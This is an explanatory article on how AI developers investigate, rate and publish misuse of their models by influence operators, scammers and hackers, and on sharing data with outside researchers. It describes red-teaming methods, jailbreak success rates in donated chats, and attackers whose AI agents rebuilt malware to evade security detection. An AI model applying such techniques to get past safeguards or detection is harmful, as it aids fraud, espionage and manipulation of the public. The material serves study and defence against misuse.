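# How AI developers share findings on misuse with outside researchers, and how this compares with internal safety work

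## What misuse reports, evaluations and red-teaming are

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, investigate customers who have tried to do harm with those models. They also test the models, mostly before release, to find out what a hostile customer could get from them. An investigation may lead to a threat report, a published account of misuse that the developer found and stopped, usually presented as a set of case studies. A test usually leads to a public summary when the model is released and to changes in the model or its safeguards, which are the refusals, automatic filters (called classifiers), monitoring and account bans that limit misuse. Developers largely decide for themselves how much of what they learn to share, and with whom.

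Misuse is the use of a model by a person or group for a harmful purpose that the developer's rules forbid. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the criminals behind a network of fake dating apps tried to use the company's model, Claude, in a scheme to defraud the apps' users. A chatbot that invents a court case for an honest lawyer has malfunctioned, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts malfunctions as a separate category of risk.

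The threat actor is whoever is behind a case of misuse, which may be a state body, a company or one person. For example, Anthropic found a single operator in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in Bengali.

An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. For example, one person might run dozens of fake profiles, each posing as a different local voter, and have them all praise the same candidate. The posts don't have to be false. In *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Ben Nimmo (2020) defines influence operations by their covertness and reserves "disinformation" for deliberate falsehood.

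### How a misuse investigation works

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes its misuse team's work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case from the company's September 2026 report illustrates each step. In it, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

Developers can first learn of misuse from automatic tools, enforcement staff, partners or public sources. Anthropic's investigators found the agency's account during wider work on influence operations. An early sign was publicly visible online. On September 11, 2025, the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Other cases begin with a tip. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender,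 and a Russian one in the Central African Republic after a message from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

The developer begins its investigation with material that no outsider has: the user's prompts, the model's outputs and the account data. The agency's prompts demanded a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so that the sites could publish automatically. They also had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Each site looked to visitors like an independent local newsroom, but the developer could see early on from the prompts that the agency was mass-producing the articles. A social media company usually notices an operation once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI developer may see the operators still planning it.

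Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. In this case, investigators tied the sites to one account because the operators had registered their domains from France within ten weeks and hosted all of the sites on shared infrastructure. The investigators traced the operation to the agency. The way the network changed political sides suggested paying clients, perhaps including one with a stake in the Congo conflict, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the work and found no evidence that a government directed it.

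OpenAI ran into a similar limit with a group that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their nationality, and connected through VPNs, which mask a user's location. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. A few real people in Israel also seemed to have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

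Anthropic disrupted the LKM network by banning the account and the organisation. A ban ends access to one company's model, but it does not take down a website or a social media account, and the people banned can try again under another name, as Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to do. The team therefore took a fifth step, strengthening, in which it built new detection methods around the network's patterns of behaviour. Anthropic does not describe these methods in detail, and a full description would presumably help the next operator avoid them.

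Investigators share their findings as the last step. Much of what they share consists of indicators, which are technical traces such as domains, account names and file fingerprints that others can use to recognise the same actor. For the LKM network, Anthropic published the identifier that linked the sites to one deployment, along with a sample of the fake outlets, and made the full list of domains and accounts available separately.

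Developers have less of this evidence once the text leaves their systems. Anthropic states that it loses visibility when an operation goes live and then depends on public research, press reports and data from other companies. OpenAI conceded in its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), that it does not always know how people distribute what its models generate. A developer's logs do not record whether anyone sees a post on Telegram or changes their mind because of it. Developers sometimes find the operators' own figures, but these are hard to trust. A Turkish company that sold an election-manipulation platform for use in Malaysia had built dashboards showing engagement in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the numbers.

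A single developer also doesn't see all the tools an operation uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently for use in other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published that February, reports that an actor may use different models at different points in the work. Much of an operation may involve none of the developer's AI. For example, ChatGPT produced the social media posts that promoted the Burke Institute, but not the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

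### The Breakout Scale

Since investigators can rarely tell who was persuaded, they report how far an operation spread. The usual yardstick is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed for researchers who have to judge an operation while it is still running. They first look for the insertion point, the place where the operators planted their content. Then they look for breakout moments, when real users, journalists or public figures carry it to a new community. The scale has six categories:

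- Category One operations stay on one platform and inside the community where they started. In 2017 a campaign against Polish protesters produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, failed to catch on, and was back at zero within a couple of hours.
- Category Two covers two situations. Either the content spreads to new communities on a single platform, or the operators post on several platforms and nobody outside picks it up. The pro-Chinese spam network "Spamouflage Dragon" had hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but the reactions to its posts came from its own members.
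- Category Three operations break out on several platforms without reaching the mainstream media. Few stay there long, because a story that spreads this widely tends to attract reporters. The QAnon conspiracy theory was at this stage before the press took it up.
- Category Four begins when mainstream media carry the content. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations that an Iranian operation had planted on a fake website.
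- Category Five requires amplification by a celebrity, a term Nimmo uses broadly enough to include politicians. One of his examples is the musician Roger Waters, who repeated a false claim, spread by the Russian and Syrian governments, that the White Helmets rescue group in Syria was fake.
- Category Six is for operations that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that include a call for violence. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the US Democratic National Committee in 2016, and their release led its chairwoman to resign. The emails were genuine.

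A rating describes an operation's potential impact at one moment, which can differ from the harm it actually causes. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged demonstrators to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The same organisation had achieved little breakout in 2014, and by late 2019 it was back to limited spread on a single platform.

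Developers also have some room for judgement when they apply the scale. Anthropic put the LKM network in Category Two, which fits Nimmo's wording exactly. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts, so the operation looks closer to Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

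High ratings are rare. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) disclosed two operations that had got material into real news outlets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian one a five and the Iranian one a four, and that few earlier cases had risen above a two. The Russian group ran a sham Latin American think tank and spread fake audio clips, one of which drew an official denial from the Bolivian government. (In Nimmo's view, hostile attention can count as breakout, since a denial may carry a story to people who had never heard it.) The Iranian group invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names. According to CyberScoop, the articles often attracted few comments or reactions, so even a rating of four is little evidence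 that an operation persuaded readers.

According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but is less suited to those that do not depend on wide exposure. In one such case from Anthropic's report, operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts in his name. Anthropic rated the operation a Two, but that rating does not capture the effect on the people who believed they were talking to a friend.

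### Evaluations and red-teaming

In an internal evaluation, the developer runs a structured test of what a model can do or will do when asked. For example, the developer might give each new model the same few hundred requests for scam emails and count how many it fulfils. Red-teaming is less scripted. Staff or invited outsiders try to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the faults. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a "red team" plays the attacker.

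Red-teaming and evaluations inform each other. *What is red teaming?*, published by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), describes an example from Microsoft. In late 2022, more than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, security, engineering and other fields probed OpenAI's GPT-4 without any added protections, looking for as many kinds of failure as they could find. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat, the product built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the protections in place. Microsoft used the failures they found to build larger datasets, so that it could measure how often each problem occurred. OpenAI also recruited 41 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release. Red-teaming can also be automated. Google DeepMind had one language model write about 500,000 questions to provoke offensive replies from another.

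A successful attack shows that a model will produce something harmful. Whether this would help a criminal depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely comparing the result with what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search.

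| | Misuse investigation | Internal evaluation | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | After release, when someone misuses the model | Mostly before release, sometimes after | Before release, and again as safeguards change |
| Whom or what the developer observes | Real users, who often hide their purpose | The model, as it responds to set tasks | The model, under attack from staff, invited experts or another model |
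| What evidence results | Prompts, outputs, account data and public traces of the operation | Scores that allow comparison between models | Examples of failures and of the methods behind them |
| Who receives it | The developer's safeguards staff; in selected cases also outsiders | The developer's staff; the public in summary | The developer's staff and any invited testers; the public in summary |

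### Who hears about the findings

AI developers publish threat reports, as well as summaries that accompany new models. They share indicators and tips with other companies, such as the tip OpenAI gave Anthropic about Kenya. They may also give governments intelligence on a particular actor or brief them on what red-teamers have found. The Frontier Model Forum treats such briefings as voluntary and often informal, unlike incident reporting, which is a formal notification.

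The fourth audience is independent researchers, including academics, journalists and civil-society investigators, whom the developer neither employs nor contracts. Some receive indicators, and others, such as All Eyes on Wagner, supply the original lead. Few get anything comparable to the archive of Internet Research Agency posts that Twitter released to the public in 2018.

People who work on misuse disagree about which practices developers should give the most weight. Some want developers to publish selected investigations, so that anyone can learn how threat actors work. Others want independent researchers to have the underlying data and take part in investigations, because a company's account of its own product needs checking. Others would share the details privately with companies and governments that can act on them, to keep them from threat actors. Still others would prioritize testing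 models before release, since an investigation can begin only after somebody has tried to misuse the model. A developer can combine these approaches. Anthropic, for example, publishes cases, passes indicators to partners and red-teams its models.

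## The case for publishing selected investigations

Supporters of published case studies argue that a developer sees parts of an operation that social media companies and governments cannot, and that others will recognise an actor or a trick sooner if they have read about it. OpenAI and Anthropic defend their own threat reports on these grounds. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that it shares its findings so that the industry and wider society "can be better placed to identify and avoid such threats". Anthropic writes that "we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". It hopes that other developers will spot similar patterns on their own platforms, and that governments and civil society will better understand how new threats take shape.

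*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which the developer had evidence that others could not see. A person with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. They also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models run on the operators' own machines. A social media company might have found some of those accounts, but it would not have seen the reports. OpenAI then searched public sources and found activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports, which is partial confirmation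 at best.

There is also a practical argument for publishing selected cases instead of everything a developer flags. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. An outsider would learn very little from a bare list of such requests, many of which would come from ordinary users. In a case study, investigators can explain why they think a particular translation was used in a fraud.

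### From collections to single case pages

AI developers adopted this kind of reporting from social media companies and the researchers who studied them. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, is now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team. According to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), he previously led threat intelligence at Meta and investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online networks. OpenAI wrote in its May 2024 report on influence operations that years of detailed reporting by platforms and independent investigators had helped make its own work possible. It published its findings partly to help them in return.

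That report covered five operations that OpenAI had disrupted within three months. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from a commercial company in Israel. One Russian group, which OpenAI called "Bad Grammar", used the models to debug a Telegram bot and write short political comments for it to post. The Iranian group generated and translated long articles for its website. The models let all five produce more text with fewer language errors. Some networks wrote replies to their own posts to make them look popular, and some operators published the models' refusal messages by mistake. None of the operations reached a substantial audience or scored above Category Two.

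Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that the results were poor because AI can generate the content, but operators still need a credible way to put it in front of people. OpenAI's February 2026 report has better evidence for this than the five cases did. A content farm with links to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. Some posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The case compares posts that one operator made with the same tool at the same time, although it was not a controlled experiment.

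OpenAI first published most of its cases in collections, in October 2024, February, June and October 2025, and February 2026. It then turned to shorter pages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) came out in June and covered two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The page on the Burke Institute followed in August and the "false front" report in October. OpenAI has also reissued older cases as separate pages. A developer can publish a single page as soon as it finishes an investigation, and a journalist can link straight to the case. Collections let readers compare a scam, a propaganda campaign and a spying attempt side by side.

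### What a case study contains

In its February 2026 collection, OpenAI wrote up its cases under four headings: actor, behavior, completions and impact. "Completions" covers what the users had the model do. The case that OpenAI named "Date Bait" shows what goes under each heading:

- **Actor:** The accounts very likely originated in Cambodia. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.
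- **Behavior:** The group advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them on to Telegram, where staff pressed them to pay for a series of "missions" at rising prices.
- **Completions:** Besides writing the advertisements and romantic messages, ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also drafted daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to extract at the end.
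- **Impact:** The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

OpenAI does not state its confidence under a separate heading, so readers have to infer it from phrases such as "very likely" and from the evidence offered for each judgement. In another case from the same collection, several accounts drafted English emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy to US officials and policy analysts. The recipients would have seen only the English, but the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional Chinese. They also worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI therefore placed the operators on the mainland.

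OpenAI adapted the headings to its material in October 2026, with parts called "Creating fakes" and "Planting articles", but each case still begins with the actor and ends with the impact.

### Operation "Dark Clark"

OpenAI named the Russian operation after "Mia Clark", the fake persona through which the operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to be a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that "Clark" hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles by the centre, many of them original research. The employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says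 Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI considered this the most complex front identity it had disrupted.

Much of the operation's other activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of it seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed Peruvian schools from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The operators reported to their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian and Polish press then ran stories about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them.

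Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes exceptions in which the operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online and prompted fact-checks.

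The operators' office work makes this case a good argument for publication. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) points out that this work shed light on campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. A reader in Warsaw who saw the story about Peruvian schools would have had little reason to suspect that the people behind it were writing to a boss in Russian.

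But staff who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". It therefore looked for outside confirmation, and found the press articles and the Polish politician's reaction. These show that the story spread, but not how many schools held an event or whether the email was the reason. On those points, Lautman cites only the operators' own reports.

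The same problem weakens the evidence about who the operators were. They wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, appeared to be based in Russia and used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from there. OpenAI also saw possible links to Politology, an organisation that reportedly continues the influence work of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. But people who habitually claim other people's work might do both without belonging to Politology, and OpenAI did not conclude whether the operators belonged to it.

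Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The reaction from a member of the European Parliament would fit Nimmo's requirement that a public figure amplify the material. The rating covers the whole operation, including the hired researchers and the fake emails, so it does not measure what ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI thought both October operations resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

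### Operation "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, presented them as Westerners and pitched articles under their names, mostly to small and medium outlets that cover international affairs and the Middle East. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026, and they appeared more often after the war between the US and Iran began. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English, draft emails to editors, write internal reports and generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

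OpenAI knew less about this actor than about the Russian one. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and their users wrote mostly in Persian and connected through VPNs. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial company's campaign for hire, but could not identify the company. Some of the evidence was public. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer. The Straits Times reports that X's public information about his account showed it had connected through an Android app from West Asia, and that Instagram's placed his account in Iran. An editor could have looked this up before publishing his work.

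OpenAI rated the two halves of the operation separately, giving the articles a Four and the comments, which drew few views, likes or replies, a Two. Separate ratings are more informative than a single score because they show which method worked. These ratings also fit a pattern OpenAI sees across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, in which operations that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. At the low end of the range, OpenAI (2025) gave a Category One rating to tweets from an Iranian operation called STORM-2035, which typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

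Still, a published article can mean different things. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but according to Bot Mutiny, NPR identified two of them as Middle East Monitor, a British site, and the community section of Daily Kos, an American one. Daily Kos staff do not review community posts before they appear, so posting there does not require fooling an editor. OpenAI also noted that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is the outlet's potential audience, and far fewer people may have read the fake journalist.

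Darren Linvill, a media forensics researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian group write text that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If so, the model helped mainly by making the group's English fluent.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic still publishes collections of cases. Its September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and follows reports in March, August and November 2025. The cases fall into seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on an existing model's outputs).

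Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose them because they were the most notable and novel activity it had found so far, so they are a poor guide to what an average banned customer does.

Anthropic's inclusion of distillation in its report shows how much a company's own position can shape what it publishes. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts that Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI labs of distillation. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign, which peaked at nearly three million exchanges with Claude a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is the main victim, although it also accuses two of the labs of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, which exposed those customers' data.

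Anthropic tries to estimate uplift in speed, scale and depth for its cyber cases. The longest case concerns a Russian-speaking espionage operator. Anthropic judges the operator's activity to be consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies in the drone industry.

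The clearest sign of greater speed was that AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the operator's malware, and rebuilt it and tried again if they had. Attackers used to lose time whenever defenders learned to recognise their tools, and Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden onto defenders. It says capable attackers can now stay ahead, "at least in theory". AI also increased the scale of the work by extracting and organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the automated work. As an example of depth, the operator stole the software for a drone's vision system and within several days had worked out its design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

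All this shows that AI did much of the work, but it is weaker evidence of uplift in the strict sense, because nobody knows how far a capable espionage group would have got without Claude. A less experienced attacker may be a better test. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, using Claude through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, and some of them included people's political opinions. Anthropic believes that such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an experienced investigator's estimate, and Anthropic does not offer a measured comparison.

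If the estimate is right, it strengthens the argument for publication. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable. People who see only the attack have therefore lost a clue to the attacker's identity, while the developer can still read what the attacker typed.

AI also did more of the work in the cyber cases than in Dark Clark. Anthropic found that in most of them, AI either carried out the attack directly or coordinated it, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. The Russian operators in Latin America, by contrast, used ChatGPT to write up their office reports.

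Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, not how much AI helped it. LKM worked much faster and at a much larger scale by using Claude to fill its fake news sites, but its network still rated only a Two.

Anthropic also reports that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This finding is encouraging, but covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

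### Whether others act on the reports

Publishing an investigation is only useful if somebody acts on it, as OpenAI did with Microsoft's information about STORM-2035, a covert Iranian influence operation. Microsoft published the information in August 2024, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, which appeared a week later, credits it with helping OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI found that the group was using ChatGPT to write comments in English and Spanish, as well as articles for five websites that posed as progressive and conservative news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that the company then shared what it knew, and that Meta confirmed an Iranian connection to an Instagram account in the network. Only Microsoft's contribution clearly depended on publication, since OpenAI could have passed its information to Meta privately.

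Microsoft and Anthropic both reported on the Russian espionage operator. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report on one of the operator's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. Anthropic cited that report in September and added how the operator had used AI to build and run the wider campaign. Anthropic also published indicators for several of its cyber cases, including network addresses the attackers used.

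OpenAI also writes for potential victims. Its reports describe scams as a "ping" (a message from a stranger), a "zing" (an appeal to strong emotion) and a "sting" (a demand for money). Someone who knows the pattern could recognise a scam even after the scammers change the name of their fake company. OpenAI gives no evidence of how many potential victims read its reports, and some get warnings elsewhere. In one of its February cases, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated had issued their own public alerts.

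Exposure does not necessarily stop an operation. OpenAI wrote about a Russian-origin campaign called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described new accounts trying to generate content for the same campaign, whose operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. STORM-2035 also returned in 2025. Earlier reports can help investigators recognise such operators when they return, but there is little sign that publicity reduced their reach. STORM-2035's tweets had almost no audience in 2025, but OpenAI had already placed the operation at the low end of Category Two when it first exposed it.

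## The case for giving researchers data and a part in the work

Readers of a threat report can see only the prompts and posts that the developer chose to describe. Josh A. Goldstein and Renée DiResta raised this problem in *Propagandists are using AI too*, an op-ed published in MIT Technology Review in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI's first report on influence operations. Goldstein studies online manipulation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). DiResta was then research manager of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigated the abuse of social media.

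They liked OpenAI's report, especially its prominent assessment of how little the operations had achieved. But they thought outsiders can learn only so much from a company's description of an operation, and that nobody should simply take a powerful company's word for it. Researchers who have the data can confirm or refute the company's claims.

Goldstein and DiResta also wanted researchers to be able to compare cases and see how misuse changes over time. Independent groups had started databases for this purpose, such as the AI Incident Database and the Political Deepfakes Incident Database. But misuse is often hard to detect from outside, since a scam message may contain no sign that a model wrote it. Goldstein and DiResta therefore asked OpenAI to share more data with researchers, and pointed to two social media companies that had done so.

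### Twitter's archive

In October 2018, Twitter published the posts and media of accounts it had connected to Russian and Iranian influence operations, including those of the Internet Research Agency. The release contained over 360 gigabytes from thousands of accounts (Washington Times, 2018). By early 2022, according to the company, now called X, it had released 37 public datasets with more than 200 million posts from campaigns in 17 countries.

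Twitter's main precaution was to hash the usernames and IDs of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, replacing each with a code. This gave some protection to real people whose accounts Twitter had included by mistake or the operators had hijacked. Researchers could still follow an account over time and see whom it interacted with.

The archive supported many kinds of research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute used it to build a website that lists each campaign's most common hashtags, most shared domains and posting patterns. *Visual Identities in Troll Farms* (Bastos, 2025) used image-recognition software to study the pictures posted by 115,474 removed accounts. Training a detector also requires examples of ordinary accounts, which the archive lacked. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) therefore added legitimate accounts that took part in online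 discussions during 26 of the campaigns.

The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. One analysis covered six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter's staff had connected three of them to China and three to Iran, and the company gave researchers the networks' posts on October 26, 2022. Of the 705,864 tweets, about 84% had received no likes, and the most successful had drawn 31,303 engagements. A company that wanted to make the threat look serious could have built a case study around that one tweet, and without the full data, readers could not have known how unusual it was.

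Outside researchers also checked who was behind the operations. Twitter could see technical signals such as IP addresses and login patterns, which might show that a network operated from China but not who ran it or whether the government had ordered it. The researchers lacked those signals but could follow the operators across platforms. DiResta recalls that this extra evidence sometimes supported Twitter's attribution and sometimes didn't.

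In summer 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts, and both gave part of the material to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The observatory's resulting study, *Unheard Voice*, examined five years of covert operations promoting pro-Western views, which neither company could have fully documented from its own data.

Twitter had already begun to restrict access. In early 2022, it stopped releasing new datasets to the public and set up a consortium of approved researchers. Members received unhashed data, but they had to work for a university, news organisation or nonprofit, propose a project in the public interest, and sign an agreement on how they would use the data. Twitter's *Expanding access beyond information operations* announced that the company would also stop naming the state or other actor behind an operation and would give researchers only the presumed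 country of origin. When the consortium opened to applicants later that year, Twitter said that tens of thousands of researchers had used its datasets, which by then numbered 52.

Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after the midterm release. DiResta writes that within months, congressional investigators and the journalists behind the "Twitter Files" were portraying contacts between platforms, researchers and government agencies as a censorship scheme, and that the cooperation collapsed. The observatory later closed, which she blames on political pressure. DiResta helped run the research that came under attack, so her account gives one side of the dispute. On an undated page published under its new name, X, the company offers the old archive for download and describes the consortium as open to applications.

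An announcement by X in 2026 shows what a bare summary leaves out. The company said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. It did not say what the others had done or whether anyone had paid attention. According to DiResta, politicians soon claimed that 200,000 Chinese accounts were manufacturing opposition to American data centres. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity himself and found it had essentially no audience.

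### Meta's archive

Meta shared its data with selected researchers rather than the general public. Gleicher (2021), then the company's head of security policy, wrote in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that it had shared information about more than 150 networks with independent researchers since 2018. In late 2020, Meta began adding recent takedowns to an archive for a small group of researchers, and a year later the archive held about 100 takedowns. It displayed posts much as they had looked when they were live, so researchers didn't have to search through large spreadsheets. Teams from Stanford, Graphika, Cardiff University, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab helped Meta improve the archive.

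Meta built the archive on CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts that it shut down in August 2024. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) places the archive inside the Meta Content Library, the company's current research tool, and describes it as open to "qualified external researchers". Meta says an outside body, the Secure Data Access Center, reviews all applications to the library. The company also posts indicators from disrupted networks on the code-sharing site GitHub, where other investigators can use them.

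Researchers seem to have lost advance notice of takedowns, which was more useful to them than the archive. Meta used to tell a few research groups about a network before removing it, so the groups could watch the accounts while they were still active. Goldstein (2024), in *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, inferred from the falling number of outside reports that this practice had slowed. He suggested that Meta also bring researchers onto its own team for short projects, as technology companies do with doctoral interns, and publish the results openly. An embedded researcher could see how the company found a network, which reports and archives usually don't show.

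### Three ways to share AI data

Chatbots pose a harder privacy problem than social media. Most of the posts in Twitter's archive had been public before the company removed them, whereas people use chatbots in private, often for medical questions, therapy or confidential work. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, sets out three ways researchers could still learn how people use AI.

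The first is for users to donate their conversations, for example by sending a researcher their downloaded chat history or installing a browser extension that records their chats. Nicholas sees few privacy problems because donors consent, but people may share more than they meant to, and someone could pose as a researcher to collect data. Researchers can reduce these risks by publishing the extension's code, having an independent expert audit it, and letting donors choose what to share and withdraw it later.

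The WildChat project gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 if they agreed to donate their conversations. Its researchers found that when users tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the jailbreaks worked 70% of the time. So donated data can reveal some misuse. But people who donate their chats may be unlike other users, and this matters a great deal for the study of threat actors, because professional scammers have little reason to donate their chats to researchers.

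Second, the company can analyse its own data and publish statistics in a transparency report. Aggregation, or combining many users' data into totals, protects privacy well because no individual conversation leaves the company. Nicholas suggests that outside experts choose some of the questions, so that companies do not publish only what makes them look good. Even then, a company may struggle to tell what its users intend. A request for an email about an unpaid bill may come from a fraudster, or from someone who needs help with an awkward conversation. Outsiders cannot check how the company classified such requests unless they can see some of them.

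Direct sharing, in which the company gives researchers access to the conversations themselves, would tell them the most and carries the greatest privacy risk. Nicholas discusses several precautions:

- The company can redact names and other identifying details, though people often reveal who they are in ways that are hard to remove.
- Vetted researchers can work in a "clean room", a secure system in which they analyse the data without being able to see or copy the raw records.
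- The company can run an analysis on the researchers' behalf and send them only the results.
- It can use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the overall patterns survive but individuals are harder to identify.

Nicholas thought it was still an open question whether any of these would protect users well enough.

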